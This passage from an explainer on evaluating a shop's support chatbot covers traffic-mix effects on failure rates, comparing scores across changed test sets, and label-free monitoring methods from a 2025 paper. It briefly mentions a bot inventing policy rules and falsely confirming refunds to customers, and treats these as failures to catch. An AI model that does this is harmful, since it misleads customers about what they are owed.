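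A bot's overall failure rate can change just because the mix of conversations changes. The shop's bot fails in 4% of order-status conversations, 40% of those in the "anything else" group and 8.9% overall. If order status falls from 60% to 50% of traffic in December and "anything else" rises from 5% to 15%, the overall failure rate becomes 12.5%, even though the rate within each group is the same. Weighting December's results by the old traffic shares gives 8.9% again. The shop needs both figures, because the first describes what customers are experiencing and the second shows whether the bot has changed.

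*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same checks before release and on live traffic, and investigating any differences in the results. If the bot passes the check for invented rules in 97% of test cases but only 90% of live conversations, the test set probably doesn't cover what customers are now asking about.

#### Scores from a changed set

Once the tests are refreshed, new scores can't be compared with old ones. Suppose the bot passes 85 of 100 cases. The shop retires 30 that it always passes and adds 20 recent failures that it can't yet handle. The same bot now passes 55 of 90, or 61%. Anyone who sees only the two percentages will think the bot has gotten much worse.

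To compare two versions after the test set changes, the shop can run both on the new set. To track scores over a longer period, it can keep perhaps 50 cases fixed for a year and report their score separately. It also has to keep the same grader, or regrade stored replies with both the old and new graders, because a new grader can change the score even if the bot hasn't changed.

A fixed subset gradually becomes less useful because policies change, users ask different questions, and developers adjust the prompt until those 50 cases pass. The subset works best if developers don't see the individual results. hamel.dev's guide accepts that scores from different sets won't be comparable and recommends tracking long-term progress with product measures such as churn, the share of customers who leave. Those measures don't depend on the test set, but prices and competitors also affect them.

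### Monitoring without labels

Teams can look for problems without expert labels or an LLM judge. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) propose three measures: what users want, whether they get it and how uncertain the model is.

To find users' goals, a language model summarises each conversation, and k-means sorts the summaries into more groups than necessary. The language model then decides whether to merge the two most similar groups, and repeats this until no more merges make sense, so nobody has to choose the final number of groups. The results were stable across repeated runs on most of the data, but not on insurance or programming conversations. When GPT-4.1 instead labelled conversations one at a time, the groups depended on the order in which it saw them. A shop that wants to compare topics from month to month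 needs the more stable method.

To measure whether a conversation is complete, Soroka and colleagues added an end marker to finished conversations and trained a small model to predict the final reply and the marker. Given a new conversation, the model predicts either the marker, which suggests the conversation is complete, or further turns, which suggest what remains to be done.

| Conversations | Small trained model, accuracy | Larger model as judge, accuracy |
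|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 92% | 92% |
| Databases and computer commands | 98% | 97% |
| Insurance | 91% | 95% |
| Programming help | 47% | 53% |

The result on programming was poor because users often got their answer in the first turn and then asked follow-up questions, so another question was always plausible.

The high scores come from an easier task than the shop's. For these four groups, the researchers made incomplete conversations by cutting complete ones short. But a support conversation can end normally and still fail, as when the bot falsely confirms a refund and the customer thanks it. The method also assumes that most conversations succeed and that each has only one goal. If the old bot regularly invented the same hygiene rule for headphones, the trained model would learn that such conversations end that way.

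The uncertainty measure maps the replies a model could plausibly give at one point in a conversation. Many different replies suggest a higher risk of error. Soroka and colleagues had no labels for actual errors, so they couldn't test whether the measure detects them. Like semantic entropy, it also misses wrong answers that a bot gives consistently.

For the shop, these methods are better for choosing which traces to read than for measuring quality. If the share of conversations that look unfinished doubles after a release, the head of support should read some of them that day, before there are enough survey answers to show a difference.
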